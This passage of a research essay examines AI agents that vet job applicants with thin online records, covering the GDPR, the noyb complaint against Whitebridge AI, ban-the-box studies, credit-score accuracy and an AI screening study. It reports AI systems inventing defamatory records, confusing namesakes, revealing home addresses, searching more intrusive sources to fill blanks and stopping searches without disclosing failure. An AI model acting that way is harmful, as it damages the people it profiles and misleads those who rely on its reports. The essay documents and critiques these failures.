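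In *The Rational Impermissibility of Accepting (Some) Racial Generalizations* (2020), Renée Jorgensen Bolinger identifies a different fault. Her example is someone who takes Jones to be a janitor because Jones is Salvadoran and most Salvadorans at the school are janitors. Bolinger objects to treating the matter as settled when a mistake would be harmful and the evidence doesn't rule one out, though she accepts the estimate that Jones is probably a janitor. The harm also builds up, because many people rely on the same generalisation and their mistakes fall on the same members of the group.

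Bolinger's reasoning helps with the earlier example, in which 3.9% of applicants without a footprint were impostors. The company may accept that estimate and arrange a video call, but it may not treat a particular applicant as an impostor. The same would be true if the figure were 80% and a call could still settle the question.

Frederick Schauer defends generalisation in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), arguing that even evidence that looks individual depends on it. A recruiter trusts a payslip only because most payslips are genuine. He is right that nobody can avoid generalising, so the moral argument can't rule out every inference from a thin record. It is strongest when the person did not choose the thin record, the decision matters a great deal to them, and better evidence is easy to get. All three conditions hold for Moreira, but they are less true of a programmer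 who deleted his profiles last week and refuses to say why.

### What European law already limits

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers employers that run their own agents. US law on background reports generally does not. Under the GDPR, an employer needs a lawful basis for the search. It must collect data for a specific purpose and may not reuse data in ways incompatible with the purpose for which they were first collected. The furniture wholesaler presumably listed Moreira so that customers could reach the accounts department. Lawyers could argue about whether an agent may use that page to check her CV, but an employer would find it much harder to justify using photographs she shared with friends.

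The data must be accurate for the purpose they serve. Someone who collects data about Moreira from sources other than her must normally tell her within a month, or when first passing the data on if that is sooner. She can obtain a free copy and have errors corrected. Under Article 16, she can also have incomplete data completed, for example by adding her own statement. This right suits a thin record because a report on Moreira may contain no errors and still leave out ten of her eleven years.

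Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. The rule may apply even if a recruiter is the one who clicks "reject". In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. If recruiters almost always followed an agent's "possible concealment", the agent's report would probably count as an automated decision too.

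The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including many that screen job applicants or help authorities examine visa applications. Providers must test these systems for accuracy, keep logs and design them so that people can oversee them. The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The new date for employment and migration systems is 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Until then, applicants in Europe have to rely mainly on the GDPR.

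The EU may weaken that law too. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to limit people's right to see their data to "data protection purposes". According to the *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of noyb, an Austrian non-profit that brings privacy cases, an employer could then refuse a worker who requested data for a labour dispute. An applicant who wanted an agent's report to challenge a rejection might also be refused. Parliament and the member states were still negotiating when noyb's report appeared. Enforcement is already light. By noyb's calculation, only 1.3% of cases before European data-protection authorities between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine.

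### The complaint against Whitebridge AI

Whitebridge AI, a company in Vilnius, sells "reputation reports" to anyone who enters a name and pays. In August 2025 the company claimed on its website to have searched about 2.6 million people and generated 560,000 reports. According to noyb's *Whitebridge.ai* (2025), the reports combine social media data, news mentions and photographs with a list of personality traits and advice on how to talk to the person. They also include a background check for adult, criminal, "toxic", political or religious content.

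Two people found their own names on Whitebridge's site and asked for their data. They received none, so noyb bought the reports on them. One contained a warning for "sexual nudity" and the other for "dangerous political content". Both warnings were false, according to the complaint that noyb (2025) filed with the Lithuanian data-protection authority on 29 September. When the two people asked for corrections, Whitebridge demanded a qualified electronic signature, which neither had, although buyers did not have to prove their identity.

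In its complaint, noyb alleges that Whitebridge had no lawful basis for collecting the data, reused posts for an incompatible purpose, failed to notify the people concerned and generated false information about them. One of the two people had a private Instagram account, but the report listed it as a source. noyb points out that Whitebridge promotes its reports for use in hiring decisions.

Whitebridge denies breaking the law. Its chief executive said in LRT's *Who's buying your digital past?* (2025) that it uses only public sources, including social media profiles not restricted by privacy settings, and deletes each report after 30 days. A company spokesperson gave a similar account in The Record's *European AI company’s ‘reputation reports’ are inaccurate and illegal, watchdog claims*. Neither reply explains how the two warnings came about.

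No authority has yet ruled on these allegations. The Lithuanian regulator decided that the problem might affect many people and opened its own cross-border investigation. Lithuanian law bars it from examining a complaint that overlaps with an inspection, so it had to drop the original one. It promised to tell noyb the outcome, which the group could appeal, but the group's annual report gives no result.

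The case is relevant to people with sparse records because a firm that sells reports has a reason not to deliver an empty one. The complaint suggests that Whitebridge's software added the warnings to make the reports more dramatic. That motive is an allegation, and a badly designed classifier could have produced the same warnings.

Language models can also invent a record without any commercial reason. When the Norwegian Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT about himself, it falsely described him as having been convicted of murdering two of his children. The answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children, which would have made the story more convincing to a stranger. noyb filed a complaint in March 2025, which was still pending with the Irish regulator when the group published its annual report.

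### Filling a gap by more intrusive means

An agent that finds little about someone can also end up searching places it should leave alone. If its report form has a field for "online activity" and the ordinary sources are empty, a blank field may look like a failure and give the agent a reason to keep searching. People with thin records face most of this risk, because the agent can fill in the field for someone with a full public record from ordinary sources.

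In *GapLeak*, Cheong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that web agents tend to turn to more sensitive sources when they cannot fill a field from the ones they are allowed to use. Those agents were completing forms for their own users rather than vetting strangers, but the pressure to fill in a blank is similar, and a vetting agent has even less reason to protect the person it is investigating.

Agents can now also link pseudonymous accounts to the people behind them, according to *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026). A dissident who writes under another name may therefore have a thin record only until an employer's agent searches more thoroughly. The agent may also link the applicant to someone else's account, an error like confusing two people with the same name, and the applicant will find it very hard to discover.

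Disclosing a home address creates a more immediate danger. *Dear Chatbots* (Sherman, 2026), by a scholar at a US privacy organisation, describes a test in which reporters at the technology site Futurism gave the chatbot Grok the names of 33 people who weren't public figures. Grok returned correct current home addresses for at least ten of them. Four other chatbots refused when Sherman asked for someone's address. People who have fled a violent partner often keep a thin record on purpose, and an agent that fills it in could put them in danger even if they get the job.

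A company can reduce these risks by listing the sources its agent may use and accepting "nothing found" as a complete answer. It should also forbid the agent from linking a person to an account they have not claimed. These limits would sometimes protect a dishonest applicant, but the company can still ask the applicant about a specific suspicion.

### When employers know less

Limits on information can also hurt the people they are meant to protect. Many US states and cities have "ban the box" laws, named after the box that job applicants tick if they have a criminal conviction. Employers covered by these laws must wait until later in the hiring process to ask about convictions.

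Suppose, using invented figures, that 10% of applicants from one group have a conviction and 30% from another. An employer that asks about convictions can treat everyone with a clean record alike, but one that can't ask may treat everyone in the second group as 30% likely to have a conviction, including the 70% who have none and could have said so.

Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr tested whether employers do this in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (2018). They sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after ban-the-box laws took effect. They randomly varied whether each applicant had a conviction and whether his name suggested he was Black or white. Employers that asked about convictions were 63% more likely to call back applicants without one. But at these employers, white applicants received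 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the laws, and 43% more after the laws removed the question. Agan and Starr concluded that employers were probably using race to guess who had a conviction, and exaggerating the real difference in conviction rates.

Jennifer Doleac and Benjamin Hansen studied actual employment in *The Unintended Consequences of "Ban the Box"* (2020). To estimate the effect of ban-the-box laws, they used a large US household survey from 2004 to 2014 and differences in when places adopted the laws. Among Black men aged 25 to 34 without a college degree, the laws reduced the probability of being employed by 3.4 percentage points, or about 5%.

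Later studies make the employment result look much less secure. In *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, Anne Burton and David Wasser corrected errors in how the laws had been coded. They found a similar drop in the survey that Doleac and Hansen had used, but no statistically significant effect in another survey with a far larger sample. Robert Kaestner and Xufei Wang's *Ban-the-Box Laws: Fair and Effective?* (2024) extended the data to later years, when many more places had such laws, and found no systematic effect on the employment of less-educated men of any racial group. In *Ban the Box, Convictions, and Public Employment* (2020), Terry-Ann Craigie found that the laws raised the chance of public employment for people with convictions by about 30%, and she found no evidence of discrimination against young minority men.

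These studies don't overturn Agan and Starr's experiment, which measured callbacks rather than jobs. Agan and Starr assigned names and convictions at random, so their experiment is better evidence of how employers react to an application. An applicant who loses a callback at one company may still find work at another, which could explain why the effect is hard to see in employment figures. The experiment covered only young men applying in two places, so the size of the effect might differ for a bookkeeper.

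Credit scoring in Austria involves similar guessing, even under the GDPR. The credit agency CRIF bases most people's scores on a few details such as address, age and gender, according to noyb. More than 2,400 people gave the group copies of their CRIF data. In a first evaluation of over 28,000 scores, men scored significantly worse than women, and people in cities scored lower than those in the countryside. The participants were volunteers, so they may not represent Austria as a whole, and the evaluation didn't establish whether the scores predicted unpaid debts. But a customer with an unremarkable financial history has good reason to prefer a score based on that history.

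A ban on all searching could therefore harm Moreira. It would hide the staff page, the only independent support for her CV, and leave the recruiter with her name, age and address. A ban on counting a missing profile against her is less risky. Employers learn something from a conviction, but they may learn almost nothing about a bookkeeper from a missing profile, so they lose little by ignoring it. Some recruiters will still believe that a missing profile means something and guess from it, as the employers in Agan and Starr's study seem to have guessed from race.

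The company can reduce guessing by asking all its finalists for the same documents. It should ask only for documents the job requires, or it will end up demanding the prospectus that Peppet feared.

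## Who has a thin record, and whether thinness predicts misconduct

The five views depend partly on who has a thin record and whether those people behave any worse than others. Surveys and credit files give a fair idea of who they are. Much less is known about how they behave, and the best evidence comes from lending and simulated hiring, not from agents that vet people.

### People who are offline or leave no trace

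In rich countries nearly everyone uses the internet. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans' Use of Internet, Broadband in 2026* (2026), 97% of US adults do, including 89% of those aged 65 and over and 91% of those with household incomes below $30,000. Still, 2.2 billion people are offline, according to *Measuring digital development* (2025) by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Developing Telecoms reports from the same figures that 94% of people in high-income countries are online, but only 23% in low-income ones.

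Using the internet doesn't create a public record, though. Someone who reads the news and pays bills online leaves nothing for an agent to find. Social media accounts are more visible, but many more people lack them than lack internet access. About 67% of people in the EU used social media in 2025, according to data.europa.eu's *Social media use in the EU*, with national figures ranging from 56% in Italy to 90% in Denmark.

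Social network use varies widely with age. Cyprus Mail's *Young people in Cyprus record highest social network usage in EU* (2026) reports from Eurostat data that 89.3% of people aged 16 to 29 across the EU use social networks. In Germany, the share falls from 85% at ages 16 to 24 to 25% at ages 65 to 74, according to osna.fm's *Germany's Social Media Use Climbs in Every Age Group*, so having no account is normal in the older group.

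Who seems to be missing also depends on where the agent looks. Pew Research Center found that 24% of US adults with household incomes of at least $100,000 use X, compared with 14% of those below $30,000. For TikTok, the figures are 29% for the higher-income group and 44% for the lower. An agent that searches only X will therefore miss a larger share of poor people than of rich people, and the reverse is true for TikTok.

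Even these figures overstate how many people an agent could find. The most popular platform in the US is YouTube, which 84% of adults use, but watching videos leaves no public trace. Some accounts are private or under a nickname. None of the surveys measured how many people a stranger could find by name.

### People with a reason to stay hidden

The US Bureau of Justice Statistics estimated that 3.4 million people aged 16 or over, or 1.3% of that population, were victims of stalking in 2019. Most US states let victims of stalking or domestic violence use a substitute postal address to keep their home address out of public records. An agent that checks such an address may find only a post-office box, which could easily count against the applicant on a fraud checklist.

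Dissidents with thin records are harder to count. Freedom House, a US organisation that monitors political rights, recorded more than 1,200 physical incidents between 2014 and 2024 in which governments targeted people abroad, including assaults, abductions and killings. Such attacks give exiles a good reason to hide, but the figure doesn't show how many of them do.

The earlier invented example assumed that 1% of applicants were impostors. Slightly more than 1% of people are stalked in a single year. Not all of them hide, but an agent that treats hiding as suspicious could plausibly flag as many stalking victims as impostors.

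### A count of missing people that was wrong by half

The most careful count of people without a record comes from US credit files. In 2015 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) estimated that 25.9 million adults were "credit invisible" in December 2010, meaning they had no credit record. It subtracted the number of people with credit records from the number of adults in the census.

Ten years later the bureau cut the estimate to 13.5 million. Kambara and Luce (2025), in *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate*, explain that the original sample had left out everyone whose record contained only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts. The bureau had also made a smaller mistake in the other direction by counting people as having a record when the only entries were lenders' enquiries.

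| Share of US adults | 2010, as first published | 2010, corrected | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit record | 11.0% | 5.8% | 2.7% |
| A record, but too little or too old to score | 8.3% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| A scored record | 80.7% | 81.6% | 87.5% |

Most of the people who had seemed to have no credit record actually had a thin one. In the original sample, a student with a deferred loan, someone with an unpaid debt in collection, and someone who had never borrowed would have looked the same. By 2020 only 2.7% of adults had no credit record, but one in eight still had no credit score. The correction doesn't break the figures down by age, income or race, so the bureau's earlier comparisons between groups still rest on the faulty sample.

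### Thin files make credit scores less accurate

Credit is the best-measured case of what a thin record predicts, because lenders can compare their predictions with what borrowers later repay. But it is only a related setting, because missing a payment is not misconduct and a credit file is much more standardised than a web search.

In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) tested how well a widely used credit score predicted which mortgage applicants would fall at least 90 days behind on a debt in the next two years. They used anonymised credit reports for 50 million US consumers, linked to property records and demographic data. Their main measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

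The AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two credit accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. Minority consumers were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts. Among all applicants, the AUC was 7% lower for minorities than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter than for everyone else.

A badly designed scoring model could have caused these gaps, so Blattner and Nelson built their own models from the records of 364,979 applicants, using up to 219 variables. They trained separate models for each group, then tried giving the smaller groups equal weight in the training data. Neither change made a meaningful difference. About half of the gap arose because minority and low-income applicants had thinner files, more past defaults and fewer kinds of loan. Most of the rest appeared among applicants who had never defaulted, perhaps because poorer people's incomes are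 less stable and a first default is harder to predict.

Even a more capable vetting agent would get only Daniela Moreira's name and job title from the wholesaler's staff page.

An inaccurate score can harm people even if it isn't lower on average. In Blattner and Nelson's model, a lender combines what the record suggests about an applicant with the average for the applicant's group. With a single record, the formula is:

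> estimate = (r × record + g × group average) ÷ (r + g)

Here r is the precision of the record (1 divided by the variance of its errors), and g is 1 divided by the variance of the trait within the group. The estimate stays closer to the group average when the record is noisier.

Suppose that a company rates applicants' reliability from 0 to 100 and the average is 50. The records of Moreira and Victor Lind, the applicant with a detailed history, both suggest 80. If g is 1, and r is 4 for Lind's record and 0.25 for Moreira's, his estimate is 74 and hers is only 56. A company that hires people above 60 would take Lind and reject Moreira, although nothing in her record is worse than in his. (These numbers are invented.)

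A thin record also distorts the estimate for an unreliable applicant. If the record suggests a score of 20, the estimate is 26 when the record is as precise as Lind's, but 44 when it is as noisy as Moreira's. A less selective company that hires everyone above 40 would then hire the unreliable applicant because the record was thin. Treating all thin records as suspicious corrects for bad applicants looking better than they are, but not for good applicants looking worse.

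Blattner and Nelson estimated that the errors in credit scores had a standard deviation 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others. Their model predicts that making the scores equally precise for both groups would shrink the gap in mortgage approvals by up to half. Nearly half of the extra approvals for minority applicants would go to people whom lenders had inefficiently rejected.

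### When people without a score default more often

A missing record can also predict a worse outcome. In *On the Rise of FinTechs* (2020), Tobias Berg, Valentin Burg, Ana Gombović and Manju Puri studied about 270,000 pay-after-delivery purchases from a German online furniture shop. About 6% of the customers had no credit-bureau score, and about 2.5% of that group failed to pay, compared with about 0.9% of customers with a score. The likelihood ratio for having no score is therefore roughly 2.5.

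That supports the suspicious view, at least about unpaid furniture bills. But more than 97% of the customers without a bureau score paid, and the shop could do better than treat them all alike. Berg and his co-authors predicted default from ten simple details of each visit, such as the type of device, the email provider, the time of day and whether the customer typed their name in lower case. Their predictions had an AUC of about 0.72 among customers without a bureau score, compared with about 0.68 for the bureau score among customers who had one.

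The details that Berg and his co-authors call a "digital footprint" are traces a customer leaves on the shop's own website. A vetting agent can't see them, and they don't show how much a stranger can find out about someone online. Some also depend on wealth, because an expensive phone counts in a customer's favour. Employers can still learn from the shop's approach, because it found other relevant evidence about people with no score.

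### How recruiters treat applicants without a profile

In a 2015 survey for the job site CareerBuilder, 35% of employers said they were less likely to interview someone they couldn't find online, according to BenefitsPRO's *More hiring pros screen via social media* (2015). The survey covered more than 2,000 US hiring and human-resources managers (SHRM, *Lack of social media presence can hurt job seekers*). In later interviews, described in NC State University's *Study Highlights Pitfalls Associated With 'Cybervetting' Job Candidates*, some human-resources professionals called the lack of a "professional" profile picture a red flag, while others worried that having a photo online invites bias. Both studies relied on recruiters' own accounts of their habits, which may differ from what they do.

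In *To be or not to be on social media*, Baker, Grimm and Ofek-Shanny (2024) asked 1,500 members of the US public and 500 people with hiring experience to score six invented candidates for a junior management job in hospitality. Each candidate had a randomly assembled CV and a table of social media information. For some candidates, the table read "no social media account found".

| What the rater saw | Change in score out of 10, experienced recruiters |
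|---|---|
| Unappealing social media content | −1.65 |
| No social media account found | −0.88 |
| Signs of mental health problems | −0.54 |
| A two-year employment gap that the CV concealed | −0.40 |
| A two-year employment gap that the CV admitted | −0.32 |

The missing account lowered candidates' ratings as much as losing 4.6 years of work experience would have. It also lowered them more than a false CV did, though only about half of the raters said they had noticed any inconsistency in work experience. Ratings from the general public fell by the same amount, 0.88 points.

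Raters could also write notes. Among recruiters whose notes mentioned the missing account, 12.6% found it odd, a red flag or a sign that the candidate had something to hide, and 13.5% complained that they had too little information. Another 9.4% counted it in the candidate's favour. Only 6% suggested asking for references or finding out more at an interview, which is what someone who holds the undetermined view would recommend.

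The comparison probably exaggerates the penalty for being absent. Candidates in the baseline group had pleasant profiles, with good grammar and hashtags such as #teamwork, so some of the 0.88 points may be a reward for having a pleasant profile. Baker and colleagues did not include candidates whose social media nobody had checked. Their raters were paid to score applications and had no company to protect, so the penalty in real hiring could be larger or smaller.

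Baker and colleagues also describe an earlier laboratory experiment by John, Barasz and Norton (2016) that separated the effect of missing information from that of refusing to answer. People rated possible dating partners who revealed good behaviour, such as donating blood, at 7.5 out of 10, those whose information was unavailable for technical reasons at 6.5, and those who refused to answer at 6. Most of the drop from 7.5 to 6 therefore came from information being missing, even when that was not the partner's fault.

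These experiments can't show whether the penalty is deserved, because their candidates were invented and have no job performance to measure. The review article *Social Media Recruitment* cites a study in which recruiters' assessments of real candidates' Facebook pages did not predict later job performance. If recruiters learn so little from a profile, they probably lose little when an applicant doesn't have one. But an agent trained on recruiters' past decisions would probably still penalise that applicant.

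### Why an old correlation can stop working

Suppose a company found, some years ago, that people without online profiles were more often dishonest. That finding could go out of date as more people come online. In 2000, only 14% of Americans aged 65 or over used the internet, so failing to find an older applicant online meant almost nothing. As more honest people get accounts that can be found, fewer of them lack one, so the absence of an account could become a stronger warning.

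Dishonest people can now easily fake a convincing online footprint. A language model can write years of plausible posts, a portfolio and several recommendations in minutes, an image generator can supply the photographs, and old accounts are for sale. Impostors such as the North Korean IT workers described earlier may have fuller records than honest applicants, in which case the lack of a profile would count slightly in an applicant's favour.

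Which change is larger probably varies by job and could reverse within a year or two. The furniture shop Berg studied has some protection against imitation, because a fraudster must buy a more expensive phone or change their habits to look like a better customer. A public profile offers less protection. Most companies that rely on a correlation like this have never measured it, and they need to keep measuring it.

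### The outcomes that employers never see

To learn whether thin records predict theft, a company would have to employ people with thin records and see how many steal. If it hires only the few who interview very well, those hires may be more honest than the people it rejected, and the company could wrongly conclude that thin records are harmless. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, and lenders call it reject inference.

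Blattner and Nelson estimated how risky rejected mortgage applicants are in two ways. They tracked how these people repaid their other debts, which was possible because more than 90% of applicants had at least one other loan or credit card. They also used the fact that US banks lend more freely just before regulators examine their record of serving local communities. The extra borrowers at those times are people the bank would normally have turned down, so their repayments show how risky such people are.

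An employer can't easily copy the first method, because no credit bureau tracks how rejected applicants behave in their next jobs, and most people would object to one that did. The second method is more promising, because a company that hires less selectively during a busy season could compare the people it hired then with its usual hires.

A direct test would be better still. The company's agent could search online for every applicant but seal the results, so recruiters hire without seeing them. After two years, someone outside the hiring team would open the results and compare rates of theft and false CVs between employees with thin records and those with full ones. Nobody would lose a job because of a search, but the company would still need a lawful basis for collecting the data.

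Such a test has to be large, because theft is rare. If 2% of employees with full records steal and 3% of those with thin records do, the company would need about 3,800 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting even a doubling, from 2% to 4%, would take over 1,100 in each. A shipping company can't manage that alone, but a large staffing agency or an insurer with many corporate clients could. The auditors would also have to check both groups equally closely, since managers who distrust people with thin records will watch them more closely and catch more of their thefts.

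A seller of dangerous DNA can't run this experiment, because a single mistake could be catastrophic. The US State Department may not need to, because it has asked most visa applicants to list their social media accounts since 2019 and presumably admitted many who listed none before 2025, when it told officers to look for evasiveness. It could compare how often visitors who listed accounts and visitors who listed none later overstayed or were arrested, among people of the same age from the same country.

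## Whether an agent can tell that nothing exists from failing to find it

A company that wants to know whether people with thin online records steal more often first needs a reliable way to identify those people. If its agent misses half of what is online, the "thin" group will include many people with ordinary records, and the comparison will mean little.

Search tools make such mistakes hard to notice. Most return the pages that best fit a query, even if none fits well, so an agent looking for a fraud case against Daniela Moreira gets ten pages whether or not a case exists. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) point out that a failed search therefore looks exactly like a successful one. Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), whose *DeepSearchQA* tests research agents, describe the agent's task as telling "I have not found it yet" from "It does not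 exist".

### The closest study of AI vetting individuals

Acelas and colleagues gave five language models the profiles of 41 real researchers in the life sciences, each with a name, an institution, an email address and an invented order for a sequence of concern. The models had to check whether the researcher worked at the institution, whether the institution did life-science research, whether it owned the email domain, and whether either of them appeared on a sanctions list. They also had to find earlier work relevant to the order. Two co-authors with experience of screening tools did the same checks by hand.

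Each model worked once with web search alone and once with web search plus three databases: the US government's list of sanctioned parties, a library of biomedical papers, and ORCID, a registry where researchers list their jobs and publications.

Gemini 2.5 Pro with the databases performed best, giving the right verdict on 90.2% of the first four checks, compared with 89.0% for the humans. That is a difference of about two checks out of 164, and the study was too small to detect a gap of less than about ten percentage points. Newer models have since overtaken all five models tested, so a current agent might do better on the same profiles.

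The model's work cost $1.18 per customer, compared with $14.04 for the humans. About $1.08 of the $1.18 paid for a person to spend a little over a minute reading the model's report and deciding what to do about the order. A reviewer can spot a worrying finding in that time but can't repeat the search, so they probably wouldn't find a record that the model missed.

Acelas and colleagues then sorted a random sample of 126 wrong verdicts by cause.

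| Cause of the wrong verdict | Humans | Models with databases | Models with web search only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departed from the rules for choosing a verdict | 35% | 39% | 42% |
| Missed information that another screener found | 35% | 35% | 17% |
| Gave no answer or an incomplete one | 18% | 20% | 23% |
| No rule clearly settled the case | 12% | 6% | 15% |
| Misread a source | 0% | 0% | 2% |

Failed searches caused 26% of all errors. That is probably a minimum, because an error counted as a failed search only if another screener had found the missing information. If every screener overlooked a researcher's new job, nobody would have recorded a failure.

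Some answers were missing for reasons other than a search finding nothing. The humans sometimes skipped the remaining checks after finding an institution on a sanctions list. The models sometimes broke the required table format, or the software failed to read their output. A recruiter who sees a blank field in a report can't tell whether the search found nothing or the formatting failed.

### Why extra databases led to less searching

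The databases improved the sanctions check more than any other check. Governments usually publish sanctions lists as downloadable files or through special interfaces, so an ordinary web search may find nothing even when a name is on the list. However, the tool searched only the US list, and some Chinese institutions appear on one country's list but not another's.

On the fifth task, finding relevant earlier work, the models did worse with the databases than without them. When they had the databases, they ran notably fewer web searches, and the databases mostly cover academic publications. This made little difference for university researchers, whose papers were both in the databases and on the web. But Acelas and colleagues had chosen many of the company researchers because of a patent or a news article, and the models with databases tended to miss those patents and articles.

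The same thing may explain why failed searches made up 35% of the errors with databases and only 17% without, though Acelas and colleagues did not examine this closely. The sample held only 17 failed searches with databases and 10 without.

Access to a database therefore helps an agent find the records it contains, but can make the agent less likely to find information elsewhere. An agent with access to a court register and a list of chartered accountants might check both for Moreira, find nothing, and never run the web search that would have found the wholesaler's staff page. Its developer can prevent this by requiring the agent to run a minimum set of web searches whatever the databases return.

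### What the study counted as correct

A "flag" in this study meant either a concern or information that was not found. This suits a DNA seller, because in either case a person will ask the customer for documents. But the 90.2% can't show whether a model had identified the right reason for a flag. If a researcher's employer could not be confirmed, a flag was correct whether the model had searched carefully or barely searched.

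The other grades would not have reliably distinguished those two models. Acelas and colleagues checked whether a cited source supported each claim, but they let statements such as "no matching records found" pass by default because it is hard to cite a source for an absence. The check therefore did not test the kind of statement that matters most for people with thin records.

The most common cause of error also shows how much the results depend on the rules. On the email check, the models failed to flag 15% of the Chinese customers they should have flagged or cleared correctly, compared with under 5% in other regions. Many of these customers were otherwise reputable researchers who had used a personal address. The study counted leniency towards such researchers as a mistake, and Acelas and colleagues expect clearer instructions to prevent most of these mistakes.

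A long list of papers and a current university post don't show that the scientist named on an order sent it, because anyone can open an email account in a professor's name. The strict rule guards against that. A reader could still reasonably call leniency here good judgement, since someone with that record is plainly a real scientist. A seller can satisfy both concerns by writing to the address on the university's website and asking whether the order is genuine.

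The study's largest limitation for people like Moreira is that every profile came from a paper, a patent or a news report. Acelas and colleagues could include only researchers they could find, and they say this may overstate accuracy for technicians, students and others with few public records. They also expect such customers to face longer reviews or closer scrutiny. The 90.2% therefore applies to people with findable records, and nobody has published a comparable figure for people without them.

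### When the record belongs to someone else

An agent that finds no record of a person or organisation can also mistake another's record for theirs. Acelas and colleagues tested this with one invented customer, who claimed to work for "PathoSense Labs" and used the domain pathosense.org. A legitimate Belgian biotechnology company uses pathosense.com. All ten configurations (five models, each with and without databases) noticed most of the other warning signs, but eight accepted the false institution. Most of those eight had found accurate information about the Belgian company and used it to clear the customer.

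The eight-in-ten figure comes from a single trick, so it is not a general failure rate. It is still worrying, because even when every fact in such a report is true and every source is reliable, the facts can describe the wrong person. Checking each claim against its source won't reveal that mistake.

In December 2025 the Sipekne'katik First Nation, an Indigenous community north of Halifax in Canada, cancelled a concert by the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac after a Google search for him produced an "AI Overview", the summary that Google's software writes above its search results. According to iNFOnews' *AI-generated content wrongly accuses fiddler Ashley MacIsaac of being sex offender*, the overview falsely said he had been convicted of offences including sexual assault and internet luring, and was listed on the national sex offender registry.

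MacIsaac later learned that the claims came from articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same last name. Godin's *AI misinformation leads to ‘mistaken identity,’ concert cancellation for Cape Breton fiddler* traces the information to a person from Newfoundland. The articles may have been accurate about him. Google's software linked them to the wrong MacIsaac based on little more than a surname and a region, and the concert's organisers took the summary as fact.

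MacIsaac has been famous since the 1990s, and his full record didn't prevent the error, though it probably helped him afterwards. The organisers confronted him with the summary, newspapers reported his denial, and the First Nation apologised in public. If an agent made the same mistake about Moreira, she might receive only a short rejection email, and the recruiter would find almost nothing online that contradicted the story.

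In February 2026 MacIsaac sued Google in Ontario for $1.5 million. He argued in his claim, quoted in Narcity's *Ashley MacIsaac files civil lawsuit against Google*, that Google should not have "lesser liability" just because its software, rather than a human spokesperson, had published the statements. He ended the lawsuit on 29 July without giving a public reason (Ridder, 2026, *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*). No court tested his claims, so the case does not settle who is liable when an AI summary confuses two people.

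### How much a matching name proves

Suppose that 50 women in a country are called Daniela Moreira, and a newspaper reports that a court has convicted one of them of fraud. If nothing else is known, the chance that she is the applicant is 1 in 50, or 2%. Now suppose the article gives an age and a city, and the applicant matches both. If 1 in 25 of the other women would match by coincidence, about two of them fit the article as well, and the chance that it describes the applicant is about 1 in 3. (These figures are illustrative.)

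An article that gave the woman's full date of birth, or named a firm on the CV of the person being researched, would nearly settle whether the two are the same person. Nine more articles about the same trial without such details would not help settle it, because they all describe the same woman. An agent that counts agreeing pages as separate evidence will still become more confident with each one.

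If the company told its agent to discard any article that lacks a date of birth, the agent would also discard reports about the right person, because newspapers often leave the date out. This would lower its search sensitivity.

It is also risky to show the recruiter an article that has a 1 in 3 chance of being about Moreira, because the recruiter may reject her after seeing "fraud" beside her name. The agent should hold the article back until it has a detail that settles who the article is about, such as a date of birth or a court file number. Someone who has no part in the hiring decision can get that detail.

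### What the accuracy of a profile leaves out

Chen and colleagues give the best figures on how accurate an automated profile can be when the agent starts with only a name and an affiliation. For the 30 well-documented researchers described earlier, their agent reported about 96 facts per person when it ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of these, 93% were true and about the right person, which leaves about seven wrong facts per profile. With GPT-4.1, accuracy was 79%, or about 21 wrong facts per person. Human analysts took 18 minutes to find about 15 facts each, all correct.

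Ordinary AI search products varied far more. GPT-4o with search and reasoning got 92% of its facts right, while Meta AI's research mode got less than 1% right. An employer that relies on a chatbot therefore can't assume it performs as well as the best agent in the study.

The agent works in rounds. It searches, extracts facts from the pages it finds, and uses those facts as keywords for the next search. Chen and colleagues keep the original name and affiliation in every round to stop the agent from drifting towards someone else. This is sensible, but it helps less when the affiliation is old or appears on few pages. If the agent took one fact about Moreira from a namesake's profile, its next searches could return more pages about the namesake, and the agent would have few true facts about Moreira to reveal the mistake.

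In a second study, 30 volunteers of different ages and occupations checked their own profiles. They confirmed 92% of the facts, so the agent's accuracy doesn't seem to depend on its subjects being academics, but they accepted only 70% of the web links. The volunteers had agreed to an audit of their public data, and the agent found an average of 68 facts about each of them, so it's unlikely that many had a record as thin as Moreira's.

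In both studies, people checked the facts the agent reported. Nobody had a complete list of what was online about each person, so the studies can't show how much the agent missed. An agent that found only the wholesaler's staff page would score 100% for accuracy even if there were twenty other pages about Moreira.

### How agents behave when the answer is missing

The rest of the evidence on missed information comes from agents that answer questions or search document collections, so it applies to vetting only indirectly. It suggests that agents often stop searching too early and seldom say that they did.

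Gupta and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-5 Pro found a spreadsheet that supposedly held all the data it needed, reported that it couldn't open the file, and stopped. Google's research agent found the same data, moved on to other sources, and got part of the answer. GPT-5 Pro at least disclosed the problem. An agent that couldn't read a court file and wrote "no concerns found" would have done worse than either.

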